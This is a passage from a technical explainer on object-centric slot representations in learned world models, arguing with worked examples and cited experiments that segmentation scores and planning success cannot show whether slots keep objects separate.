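Finally, a score may give little weight to the object that matters for the task. Nazirjonov and colleagues compared slot quality with planning success on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. FG-ARI and mBO started high, and further increases soon stopped corresponding to better planning. The large arm dominated both scores, while the small cube contributed little.

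### Why performance can't establish separation

A model with mixed slots can perform exactly as well as one with separate slots. Suppose one slot contains the player's position $p$ and another the monster's position $m$. A second model instead stores

$$s_1=\frac{p+m}{\sqrt2},\qquad s_2=\frac{p-m}{\sqrt2}$$

Neither slot now describes a single object, but a flexible enough predictor can recover $p$ and $m$, predict their motion, and mix them again. A planner that adds up squared differences between slots, as GOLeWM's does, would also make the same choices with mixed slots as with separate ones. Suppose a plan leaves the player 2 pixels from the goal and the monster in the right place. With separate slots, the squared differences add up to $2^2+0^2=4$. With mixed slots, each slot is off by $\sqrt2$, so the total is $2+2=4$.

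Donninelli and Panizon found that GOLeWM planned well even though the pusher's slot also carried information about the block, and that removing the loss that sharpened its masks barely affected planning. The predictions of OODP and MAOP depend on their masks, but even their accuracy doesn't show which mask carried the information.

A model can also do without slots if the network reading its representation is powerful enough. In experiments by Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, a two-layer network usually answered questions better from slots than from the DINOv2 features used to make them. A five-layer network did almost as well from the features as from the slots.

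An agent with separate slots can still perform badly for reasons unrelated to leakage. Yoon and colleagues used SLATE's slots with two networks for combining them. The agent found the odd object 98 per cent of the time with a transformer, but only 24 per cent of the time with a simpler network.

The training objective can have a similar effect. *Causal-JEPA* (2026) reports that replacing image patches with slots sharply reduced planning success on PushT. Training the slot model to infer hidden slots brought success back to about the level of the patch models, with a representation 1.02 per cent the size. But Nazirjonov and colleagues found that hiding slots during training made planning on PushT worse when the model didn't receive the agent's position as a separate input.

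Even with perfect slots, a planner can misjudge how far it is from the goal if the slot order changes. Donninelli and Panizon note that GOLeWM's planner compares slots by number, and they suggest matching them explicitly. Suppose the player is at 10 and the monster at 30 in both the current image and the goal image, but the encoder swaps their slots in the goal image. The planner would calculate a squared distance of $20^2+20^2=800$ even though it had already reached the goal.
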